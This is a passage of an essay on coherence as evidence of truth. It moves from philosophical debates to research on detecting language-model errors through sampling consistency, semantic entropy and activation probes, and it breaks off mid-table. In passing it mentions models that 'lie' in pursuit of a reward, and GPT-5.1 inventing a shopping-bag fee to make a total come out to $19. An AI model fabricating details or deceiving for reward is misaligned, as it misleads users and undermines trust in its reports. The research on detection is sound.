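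Coherentists usually answer by giving a special role to beliefs that lie close to experience. BonJour calls these beliefs "cognitively spontaneous", meaning roughly that a person acquires them without inferring them from other beliefs, as when she looks up and finds herself believing that it is raining. He requires a system of beliefs to include laws that attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of them. This meets the objection, but Olsson suspects that the requirement about observation, rather than coherence, provides all the justification in BonJour's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often classify such theories as weak foundationalism, the view that coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have a little support of their own.

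Van Cleve also points out that judging whether facts cohere takes general knowledge that the facts themselves don't supply. A man remembers seeing and smelling a skunk last night and closing the lid of the rubbish bin, and now finds the bin knocked over. These facts fit together only for someone who already knows how skunks behave. In the same way, the user's general knowledge of bias checks can make the model's account of one seem coherent to her.

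### More detail, less probability

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that a more coherent story can be less likely to be true. Their detective has strong evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that the witness saw Dunnit's identical twin. Adding the twin makes the story much more coherent, but it cannot make the story more probable, because it adds a claim that may be false.

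This argument is flawed because it leaves out the evidence for the extra claim. In a smaller example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, Carl that Tweety cannot fly, and Rick that Tweety is a penguin. Rick's report explains how the other two can both be true. Suppose Tweety is one of 100 animals in a shelter: 49 birds that can fly, 49 animals that are not birds and cannot fly, one penguin and one ostrich. Before anyone reports anything, the chance that Tweety is a flightless bird is 0.02 and the chance that Tweety is a penguin is 0.01, so the longer story, which includes Rick's claim, is less probable.

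Now suppose Jane and Carl each make their statement with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and Rick says "penguin" with probability 0.8 if the animal is a penguin and 0.02 if it is not. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the chance that both are right is about 0.08. After Rick has spoken, the chance that all three are right is 0.61, so the longer, more coherent story is far more probable than the shorter one was. Luc Bovens and Olsson made the same point in 2002 with a different example.

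Rick's report helps because he is another witness, who would rarely say "penguin" if Tweety were anything else. If Jane had instead added the penguin herself after hearing Carl, to rescue her story, the detail would have improved the coherence just as much but provided no new evidence, and Klein and Warfield's arithmetic would apply in full. GPT-5.1 added this kind of detail when it invented a shopping-bag fee to reach a total of $19. Asking a model to explain an oddity may therefore make its story more coherent but less probable.

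### Why no measure of coherence tracks truth

To ask whether more coherence means more truth, one needs a way of measuring coherence, and philosophers have proposed many. A simple one is overlap:

P(A and B) / P(A or B)

It equals 1 when two statements coincide. Tomoji Shogenji proposed another in 1999:

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

This measure also depends on how specific the agreement is. With ten equally likely suspects, two witnesses who both say "Steve did it" score 10, while two who both say "Steve, Martin or David did it" score 3.3. Both pairs score 1 on the overlap measure.

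Olsson finds a counterexample to each measure. If two people watch a die being thrown and both report a one, their overlap is perfect. If a hundred people watch, and 99 report a one while the last reports "a one or a two", the overlap drops to 0.5, yet anyone would be more confident of a one in the second case. Shogenji's measure fails on trivial statements. Two witnesses who both report only that the die showed some number are certain to be right, but they get a score of 1, which is lower than the score of any pair who agree on something informative.

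In 2003 Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that no other measure can do better, even if all the witnesses are independent and equally credible. They found two sets of statements where the quality of the witnesses determines which set is more probable. The table gives a made-up example. Each story consists of three statements, each reported by a different witness. "Weak" witnesses are twice as likely to make a statement if it is true as if it is false, and "strong" ones ten times as likely.

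| | Story X | Story Y |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand: all three statements true | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Beforehand: exactly one false | 0.2 | 0 |
| Beforehand: exactly two false | 0 | 0.9 |
| Beforehand: all three false | 0.7 | 0 |
| All true, after weak witnesses report them | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| All true, after strong witnesses report them | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Story X is more probable if the witnesses are weak, and story Y if they are strong. A measure of coherence depends only on the statements, so it must rank the stories the same way in both cases. Ranking either story first is therefore wrong for one kind of witness, and a tie is wrong for both. Olsson proved a similar theorem in 2005 with only two witnesses who say the same thing.

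Despite these impossibility results, coherence can be a reasonable rule of thumb, though it is not a guarantee, and how often it misleads depends on the cases that come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost every established measure, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one. Incoherence can also be a good reason to reconsider a set of beliefs. But the impossibility results are a reason not to read any fixed score, such as VECTOR7's strength, as a probability of truth without asking how credible the replies were to begin with.

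### Huemer's second thoughts

Huemer later decided that his 1997 argument had not refuted coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 paper of the same name, he traces the problem to the argument's assumptions and argues that conditional independence is stronger than coherentists need. It is meant to rule out one witness copying another, but a weaker condition is enough for that. Given the first witness's report, the second need only be more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Under this condition, two reports that give a claim no support individually can support it together.

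Huemer himself points out that this repair has the odd consequence that if both witnesses fail to assert the claim, that also becomes evidence for it. To avoid this, he changes the definition of a worthless report from one that leaves the claim's probability unchanged to one that leaves it unchanged if the other witness does not back it up. This makes all the coherentist's commitments compatible.

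Under Huemer's new definition, a single report still has some credibility of its own. Suppose we have heard the first witness and not yet asked the second. If the second agrees, the probability of their claim will go up, and if she does not, it will return to its starting value. Since she may agree, the first report has already raised the probability a little, which is the credibility that Lewis asked for. Huemer has shown that probability theory does not rule out coherentism as he defines it, but not that agreement between reports that are individually worthless in the old sense can raise the probability without the strange result about silence. He still finds coherentism implausible.

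He also objects to the idea that coherence depends only on content, an idea the impossibility results rely on. Two witnesses who independently assert the same thing give us two pieces of evidence, but one witness who asserts it twice gives us only one, even though the contents are identical. Critics of coherentism can accept this point. It also matters when we ask a model the same question twice, because the second answer's value as evidence depends on how the model produced it.

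Most of the disputants end up close to Lewis's original position that coherence can amplify existing credibility but cannot create it. Van Cleve and Olsson both endorse this position in outline. Dissenters include Ted Poston, who argued in 2021 that the limit comes from the probabilistic framework and does not apply to theories that understand coherence as explanation.

### What people do when they tell a story twice

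Lewis's witnesses are idealised. Psychologists studying real witnesses have looked mostly at whether one person tells the same story on two occasions, which is also what the police can observe most easily. In-Mind's *Seeing and Believing* describes how police officers distrust accounts that change between tellings, lawyers use the changes to discredit witnesses, and American courts instruct juries to consider consistency.

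Researchers test whether consistent witnesses are accurate by showing volunteers a filmed crime or a staged incident, then interviewing them within half an hour and again up to two weeks later. Because the researchers know what happened, they can check every statement. In a 2006 experiment by Gilbert and Fisher, statements that witnesses repeated in both interviews were 95% accurate, and statements that they contradicted were 49% accurate. The second figure could not have exceeded 50%, because if a witness says that the robber was clean-shaven and later that he had a beard, at least one answer is wrong.

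Other changes were much weaker signs of error. Details that a witness gave only in the first interview were 93% accurate, and details that first appeared in the second were 87% accurate, although lawyers often treat late additions as suspect. New details were less accurate in other experiments, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

A contradiction is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the rest of a witness's testimony. Across several experiments, the correlation between how often witnesses contradicted themselves and how inaccurate they were overall was mostly between 0 and 0.35. Brewer, Potter, Fisher and colleagues (1999), in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, found that contradictions somewhat predicted overall accuracy. But when they divided accounts of a bank robbery into parts, such as the offender's appearance and the bystanders' actions,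 a witness's accuracy on one part did not predict accuracy on the others.

These witnesses were honest and had seen the event, so most of what they said was true, and much of the 95% reflects that rather than the consistency check. A liar's account has a different origin, and all of its parts may be false. Vrij, Granhag and Mann pointed out in 2010 that good liars often repeat what they said before, which can make them more consistent than people who are telling the truth. An honest witness searches her memory again each time and may recall something new. An examiner who expects true stories to stay the same would then doubt her and believe the liar.

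## What repeated sampling can and cannot show

A language model that gets the same question in a fresh conversation has no access to its earlier answer. It generates a new one, choosing each fragment partly at random, according to probabilities that it computes from the question. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data often mentioned the footballer puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, so the choice will differ between samples. Learned facts should therefore recur across samples, while invented ones should vary.

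Drawing more samples from a model shows more precisely which answers it tends to give and how often. The extra samples are not independent evidence that an answer is correct, because they all come from the same probabilities.

### Ten answers and one number

Much of the later work builds on *SelfCheckGPT* and on semantic entropy, a method Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed semantic entropy into a general three-step detector.

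They first draw ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1. (The temperature sets how much chance enters the choice of each fragment. Near 0, the model almost always takes the likeliest one.) They then sort the answers into groups that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and another language model, GPT-3.5, makes that judgment. Finally, they compute the entropy of the groups, which is higher the more evenly the answers spread over them:

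semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is a group's share of the total probability, and the sum runs over all groups. A simpler variant defines p as the group's share of the ten samples. It needs only the text of the answers and works about as well.

Take the question of which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is KRAS G12C, and Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that sometimes gave this answer and sometimes "G12D". Suppose that ten samples, each worded differently, divide as follows:

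| Answer | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| G12V | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all meant different things. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten different wordings would count as ten different answers, and the score would be 2.30 even for a model that named G12C every time.

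The score is assigned to the question, so a user who received "G12C" and a user who received "G12D" would both see 0.90. If the pass-fail criterion rejects everything above 0.5, both answers fail, and the correct one is a false fail.

Someone who wants an answer rather than a warning can take a *majority vote* and accept the most common answer, here G12C. The vote is right whenever the model gives the right answer more often than any other, even if that answer makes up less than half of the samples. Drawing more samples makes the result steadier, but it cannot change which answer the model is most likely to give. If a model answered "G12D" six times in ten, a vote over a thousand samples would almost certainly return G12D.

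### Arbitrary errors only

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary word problems. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step and 0.687 for an activation probe they trained on questions with known answers. The probe did worse still on kinds of question that were not in its training set.

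Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for confabulations, which they call arbitrary errors. They exclude cases in which a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, or makes a systematic error of reasoning. These failures can look like confabulations to a user, but they have other causes. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with them and does not guarantee that an answer is factual.

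The test nevertheless counted every wrong answer as an error, whether or not it was arbitrary. They therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. They infer that confabulations made up a large part of the errors, because a method that detects only confabulations beat methods that can also detect other errors. That inference applies to models from 2023, and the mixture of errors may differ in others.

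### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

A biography makes dozens of claims, and two accurate biographies of the same person may have little in common because one focuses on her family and the other on her career. Comparing them as wholes would make a difference in topic look like a disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 separate claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy across those answers and the original claim identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

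Manakul and colleagues skip the questions and compare each sentence with whole passages. They let the model write one passage at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1. Then they ask a language model whether each of the 20 samples supports each sentence in the first passage. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's suspicion score. If 13 samples fail to support a birthplace, six support it and one reply is unclear, the score is 13.5/20, or 0.675.

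Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote about people and topics from Wikipedia. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate. The results are reported as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which can be read as the average share of flagged sentences that are true hits as a detector flags more and more sentences. Random guessing scores about as high as the share of sentences the detector is looking for, so the baseline is 73 out of 100 for inaccurate sentences and 27 for accurate ones. SelfCheckGPT scored 93 and 67, while the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words scored at best 88 and 54.

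Part of the success came from easy cases. In 32 of the passages GPT-3 had invented everything. When Manakul and colleagues left these out and looked only for seriously inaccurate sentences, the score was 53 against a baseline of 30. Comparing the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples raised the score to 65. On the easier task of finding any inaccurate sentence across all the passages, the real article did almost no better than the samples.

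The check asks whether each sample supports a sentence, so a sample that omits a detail counts against it. A true but obscure detail that the model mentions only occasionally can therefore get as many "no" replies as an invented one. A variant of SelfCheckGPT avoids this by counting only contradictions, and it did almost as well (92.5 and 66). Both versions judge whole sentences, which can be partly true and partly false.

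### A guarantee for programs

None of these scores has a proof connecting it to the truth. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, found such a proof for computer programs. No judge has to decide whether two programs mean the same thing, because anyone can run both on the same input and compare the outputs.

Suppose a model writes programs for a given task. Let E, the error, be the chance that a sampled program gives the wrong output on a typical input. Let D be the chance that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on such an input. Valentin and colleagues call D "incoherence", though in the terms used so far it is a lack of consistency. They prove that

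D ≤ 2E

The proof takes two lines:

1. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, they cannot both match the correct output, so at least one of them is wrong.
2. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, E + E.

Rearranging the inequality shows that the error is at least D/2. Correct programs never disagree, so a single disagreement proves, without a reference solution, that the model sometimes gets the task wrong. It does not show which program is faulty.

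The reverse does not hold, because the absence of disagreement proves nothing about the error. In the following cases, a wrong program fails on every input:

| What the model writes | Error E | Disagreement D | Error that D proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a right program | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% right, 10% the same wrong program | 0.10 | 0.18 | at least 0.09 |
| 10% right, 90% the same wrong program | 0.90 | 0.18 | at least 0.09 |
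| Always the same wrong program | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong, each time differently | 1.00 | 1.00 | at least 0.50 |

The chance of drawing one program of each kind is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, whether the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A majority vote would succeed with the first model and fail with the second, but the samples alone don't show which model produced them.

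The inequality also applies to the sotorasib question, as long as the question has exactly one right answer and the grouping is correct. Two random draws from those ten answers, with replacement, agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46, and disagree with probability 0.54. If the ten samples are representative, at least 27% of the model's answers are wrong. The actual error rate is 40% because the target is G12C. If the target were G12D, the same samples would have an error rate of 70%.

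Valentin and colleagues also calculate how many trials it takes to rule out frequent disagreement. Each trial draws a new pair of programs and a new input. If the programs differed on at least 5% of draws, the chance that 59 independent trials would all agree is less than 5%. So 59 agreements in a row are good evidence that the model is consistent on the task, but they put no upper limit on its error.

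### Sixteen models and two benchmarks

To see how much error the inequality detects in practice, Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each of 590 small Python tasks, 426 from the MBPP benchmark and 164 from HumanEval. They ran the programs on about 1,000 inputs per task. They used the benchmarks' reference solutions only to measure the true error.

Averaged over the models, disagreement revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. There were no false alarms, as the proof requires. On tasks without any disagreement, the average error fell from 30% to 19% on MBPP and from 11% to 5% on HumanEval. Agreement was thus evidence of correctness on both benchmarks, but it did not guarantee it.

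With GPT-4o on MBPP, sampling two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72%, and 50 exposed 81% at five times the cost of ten. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81% because the programs became more varied. A model can therefore pass a consistency check at a low temperature merely because its outputs had little chance to vary.

The averages hide large differences between models. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, an extended version of the paper, give figures for each one. These are for HumanEval:

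| Model | Error on all tasks | Error on tasks without disagreement | Faulty tasks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 6.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.6% | 70% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 21.4% | 2.6% | 92% |

Agreement among samples was a strong sign of correctness for LLaMA 3 8B, a small model, but told almost nothing about correctness for Claude 4 Opus, whose error rate was practically the same with or without it. Part of the contrast arises because LLaMA's samples agreed mainly on the easiest tasks. But when Claude did make an error, it mostly repeated the same one in all ten samples. Not all strong models behave this way. DeepSeek-Coder R1 had nearly as low an error rate (7.2%), and disagreement among its samples revealed 75% of the tasks it got wrong.

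Disagreement was much better at comparing models than at judging single tasks. Valentin and colleagues ranked 16 models by how many tasks they solved according to the reference solutions, and again by how many tasks showed no disagreement. The rank correlations were 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. Within a model, the correlation between disagreement and error across tasks averaged only 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval. They conclude that disagreement can replace reference solutions for ranking models. That worked because the models that were right more often were also more consistent. But a model that returned the same useless program for every request would rank first by disagreement, so the substitution is safe only while developers have no reason to aim for consistency itself.

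### Questions with several right answers

The first line of the proof assumes that each input has one correct output. Valentin and colleagues state this assumption and list ambiguous task descriptions among the threats to their results. Suppose the task is to return any divisor of a number except 1 and the number itself. For 12, one program may return 3 and another 4. Both are correct but they disagree, so the guarantee against false alarms no longer holds.

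In free text, correct answers often differ from sample to sample. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The exact date implies the year but not the reverse, so Farquhar and colleagues' procedure put the answers into separate groups and raised a false alarm. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", and adds that open questions may have several correct answers that do not imply each other. For example, a well-informed model asked to name a Dickens novel has about fifteen correct answers to choose from, so its entropy will be high even when every answer is correct.

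*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured this effect. On questions with several right answers, correct replies had higher uncertainty scores, closer to those of wrong ones, so the two were harder to separate. Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect. A model often settled on one reading and gave the same answer every time, so its uncertainty scores were lower than those for wrong answers. For example, a model asked when "the war" ended may give the same year ten times out of ten, but for a different war from the one the user meant.

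A single entropy figure mixes these causes. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) proposes to separate them by computing semantic entropy while varying only the prompt, then only the model, then only the random choices made during generation. High entropy across prompts points to an ambiguous question, and high entropy across versions of the model points to a gap in knowledge. The causes still overlap, since an ambiguous prompt can also make the random choices more varied. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that knowing whether a question is ambiguous makes it easier to predict errors from uncertainty, but its predictors must be trained on questions labeled for ambiguity.

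Long answers also make semantic entropy less useful. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions, and the number of groups rose with the average length of the answers (a rank correlation of 0.83). Longer answers contain more details, and a single different detail can put an answer in a new group. When all ten answers to a question fall into separate groups, the simple version of semantic entropy is always 2.30, so it cannot distinguish between such questions. The remedy is to ask for short answers or to test one claim at a time.

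### Biographies and competition mathematics

Solutions to mathematical problems are long and can reach the same result by several routes, so they combine most of these difficulties. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the sampling approach worked on the GPT-3 biographies from Manakul and colleagues' study and on 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each problem, and the researchers checked one of them against a human solution. Only 137 of the checked solutions (14%) were fully accurate.

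In the version of the check closest to SelfCheckGPT, another model reads each solution alongside the other samples and reasons about whether they support it. The AUC-PR scores below come from two such judges:

| | Biographies | AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| Finding accurate text: guessing | 27 | 14 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 75 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 62 | 58 |
| Finding inaccurate text: guessing | 73 | 86 |
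| GPT-4o as judge | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 91 | 95 |

Muhammed and colleagues conclude that all their methods detect wrong solutions well but fail to recognise right ones, and that the difficulty lies in mathematics itself. The guessing rows, calculated from their counts, make both conclusions less clear. A score of 95 for finding wrong solutions is not far above the 86 expected from guessing, and the simplest method, which looks for rare words, scored 85.7, no better than chance. Some of the classifiers they trained on mathematical reasoning reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.93 for wrong solutions, but calling every solution wrong also scores 0.93.

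GPT-3.5 scored almost as high at recognizing correct responses in mathematics as in biographies, while GPT-4o, the better judge of biographies, fell to 31 in mathematics. For both judges, the correlation between the suspicion scores and the human labels fell from above 0.7 on biographies to about 0.3 or less on mathematics.

A likely reason is that GPT-4o rarely solved these problems. If a model finds the right solution in one attempt out of five, that solution disagrees with the other four, and a consistency check flags it as an outlier. This happened less often with the biographies, since a model that knows where someone was born will usually say so each time. Comparing whole solutions also adds noise, because two solutions can share most of their steps and differ in the last one, as Muhammed and colleagues note, or share only the result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so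 comparing the final numbers would have avoided this noise, but a lone right answer would still have disagreed with the rest.

### Unanimous and split answers

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, did compare final answers only. They put 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and drew five samples each time. The prompts were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits. The majority answer counted as the model's answer, and the entropy of the five served as the suspicion score. The 520 results divide as follows:

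| | Majority answer right | Majority answer wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five samples agree | 381 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Samples differ | 38 | 61 | 61.6% |

In these counts, right answers were unanimous 91% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time, so unanimity multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 2.3. A split was six to seven times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, so disagreement was much stronger evidence of error than agreement was of correctness, consistent with the inequality for programs. Still, treating every split as a fail would have wrongly rejected 38 right answers.

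The score separated right from wrong much better on the instructions (AUROC 0.963) than on the mathematics (0.680) or the multiple-choice questions (0.656). The high figure is misleading because the score already contained the ground truth. For the instructions, Arana and colleagues used a program to check whether each reply obeyed the constraint, then computed the entropy of those verdicts instead of comparing what the models wrote. A user who has such a program does not need to look at consistency. The other two figures are a fairer measure of what five samples reveal.

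Arana and colleagues also used disagreement to decide when to ask again, adding an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3% when they did this only for split answers, and to 100% when they did it for every prompt. Accuracy would reach 92.3% if the second attempt corrected all 61 wrong majorities among the split answers and made no right answer wrong, and 100% means that it also corrected the other 40. That is hard to believe for multiple-choice questions on which the models had scored between 60% and 82%, so these figures deserve little weight.

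The 40 unanimous errors were two fifths of all errors, and no entropy threshold could have caught them, because their entropy is zero. Their share depends on the questions and the model. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong.

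## Answers that are consistently wrong

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) exactly defines unanimous errors like these, counts them in models of different sizes, and tests whether detectors other than consistency checks find them.

### Fifteen samples that match

Tan and colleagues take the model's answer at temperature 0. If it is wrong, they draw 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5 and compare all 16 by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The error is self-consistent if all 16 mean the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

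The rule counts an error as consistent only if all 15 samples match. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will give it in all 15 samples just 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), so the rule often classes fairly stable errors as inconsistent. The low temperature has the opposite effect because it makes the samples more alike.

In the study, nine models answered questions from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). Five came from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and four from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

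A larger model may give as many consistently wrong answers as a smaller one, but not all to the same questions. It may correct some of the smaller model's repeated errors and consistently give a wrong answer to other questions, on which the smaller model's answers varied.

### How other detectors cope

For each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues built two test sets of equal size. In one, all the wrong answers were inconsistent errors, and in the other they were all self-consistent. The detectors were the probability that the model had assigned to its own words, the model's verdict when asked whether its answer was true, semantic entropy, and an activation probe. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

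| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Activation probe, trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Activation probe, trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy fails on consistently wrong answers almost by definition, because it measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. If every wrong answer in a test set has an entropy of exactly zero, each one ties with the right answers whose samples also agree and gets a lower entropy than the right answers whose samples vary. AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so it cannot exceed 0.5, and it is 0.45 if the samples vary for one right answer in ten. Across the four models and two question sets, the actual values ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

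The other rows are more informative because those detectors do not compare samples and still did worse. The model also tends to assign high probability to the words of a self-consistent error and to endorse the error when asked. Performance fell least for the activation probe, so the model's activations carry some trace of these errors, although the trace is weaker and transfers less well to a new kind of question.

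### Adding a second model's activations

Models seldom shared these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier. The verifier does not answer anything. It only processes the text, and a second activation probe turns its activations into a suspicion score. The final score is a weighted average:

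score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the verifier

They choose the weight λ by trying values between 0 and 1 on questions with known answers. On Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, adding the second probe raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87, or from 0.73 to 0.83 when both probes were trained on TriviaQA instead.

On self-consistent errors in SciQ, Qwen2.5-7B's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised the score to 0.836 if the verifier was another Qwen and to 0.845 if it was a Llama, so a different family helped slightly more. The large verifiers helped most, raising the score to 0.869 with Qwen2.5-72B and 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, which means that the combined score depended only on the verifier. Much of the benefit may therefore come from consulting a model that has learned more science, whether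 or not its errors are independent of the first model's.

The verifier needs only the text of the answer, so in principle someone could use an open model to check a commercial chatbot. But the probes must be trained on answers that someone has already graded.

### Fewer errors, and a larger share that repeat

Some of the trouble with larger models follows from arithmetic. Suppose a small model and a larger one each answer 1,000 questions, and 90% of each model's right answers are stable. Both models make 50 errors that repeat across samples. The small model makes another 300 that vary, and the larger one makes another 60.

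| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (stable) | 650 (585) | 890 (801) |
| Varying errors | 300 | 60 |
| Repeated errors | 50 | 50 |
| Share of errors that a consistency check misses | 14% | 45% |
| Share of stable answers that are right | 92% | 94% |
| Share of varying answers that are right | 18% | 60% |

The check now misses almost half of the remaining errors because the easily detected ones are gone, not because any error has become harder to detect. A stable answer is still usually right, and slightly more often when it comes from the larger model. But that model was already right 89% of the time, so knowing that an answer is stable adds little. Stability multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 6.3 for the small model and by 2.0 for the larger one.

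A varying answer is probably wrong if it comes from the small model, but more likely right than wrong if it comes from the larger one. Discarding every varying answer from the larger model would remove 60 errors but also 89 correct answers.

Some errors on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, persist when models are sampled repeatedly. On 1,037 questions, the first answers of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were wrong 83 times in total. A majority vote over five samples corrected 45 of these errors and left 38, or 46%. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes the errors of leading models as deterministic because voting improved their scores by less than two percentage points, but the gain was small mainly because there were so few errors to correct.

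### Reasoning makes errors more alike

Arithmetic is only part of the explanation. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares Qwen3's direct answers with those it gives after writing out a chain of reasoning. The same network produces both, so the two modes differ only in the reasoning. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem in each mode, using two model sizes and five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

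He measured how alike the errors were by the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives five wrong answers and four are the same, six of the ten possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.6. With reasoning switched on, this probability rose in all ten comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, for example, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. On difficult four-option science questions, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77.

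Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the problems they still got wrong could have been harder ones. To rule this out, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes had produced at least two wrong answers. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, and the other nine all differed in the same direction.

Reasoning still helped overall, reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. Someone who checks a reasoning model by asking again will see fewer errors, but when the model is wrong, it is more likely to repeat the same wrong answer.

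### High agreement on hard questions

Stable answers are usually right on questions that are easy for the model, but on hard ones they can be right about half the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer-science course drew from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, with 50 samples per question. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

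On average, 89% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the majority answer, against 82% for the mini version, but GPT-4.1's majority answers were right slightly less often (48% against 52%). In about three quarters of the cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so high agreement gave a user almost no indication of whether an answer was right.

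Shuffling the answer options showed that some of the agreement came from the models favouring certain positions in the list. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of errors among the mini version's high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

The course participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions, so Ding reran 48 of the questions with fixed versions and found the same pattern. He also ran an exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, all much newer than the models Tan and colleagues tested. The most capable of the three again gave answers that were more consistent than its accuracy justified.

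Two studies extend the finding beyond ordinary question answering. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured whether models apply a concept the same way across related prompts. In a medical case study, more consistent models were more prone to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even among models with similar benchmark scores. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) examined diffusion language models, which generate text by refining it over several steps. Repeated errors again formed a separate group that was harder to detect, from both the final answers and the intermediate steps. The questions in this group varied by model.

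### Consistency crossed with confidence

A model can repeat an answer without assigning it a high probability. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) sorts errors into four types by whether the samples agree and by *token confidence*, the probability the model gave to the tokens (fragments of text) it chose. He then predicts which of three families of methods should detect each type: consistency checks, methods that read token probabilities, and judges, which are language models that rate the answer.

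| Type | Samples | Token confidence | Methods that should notice |
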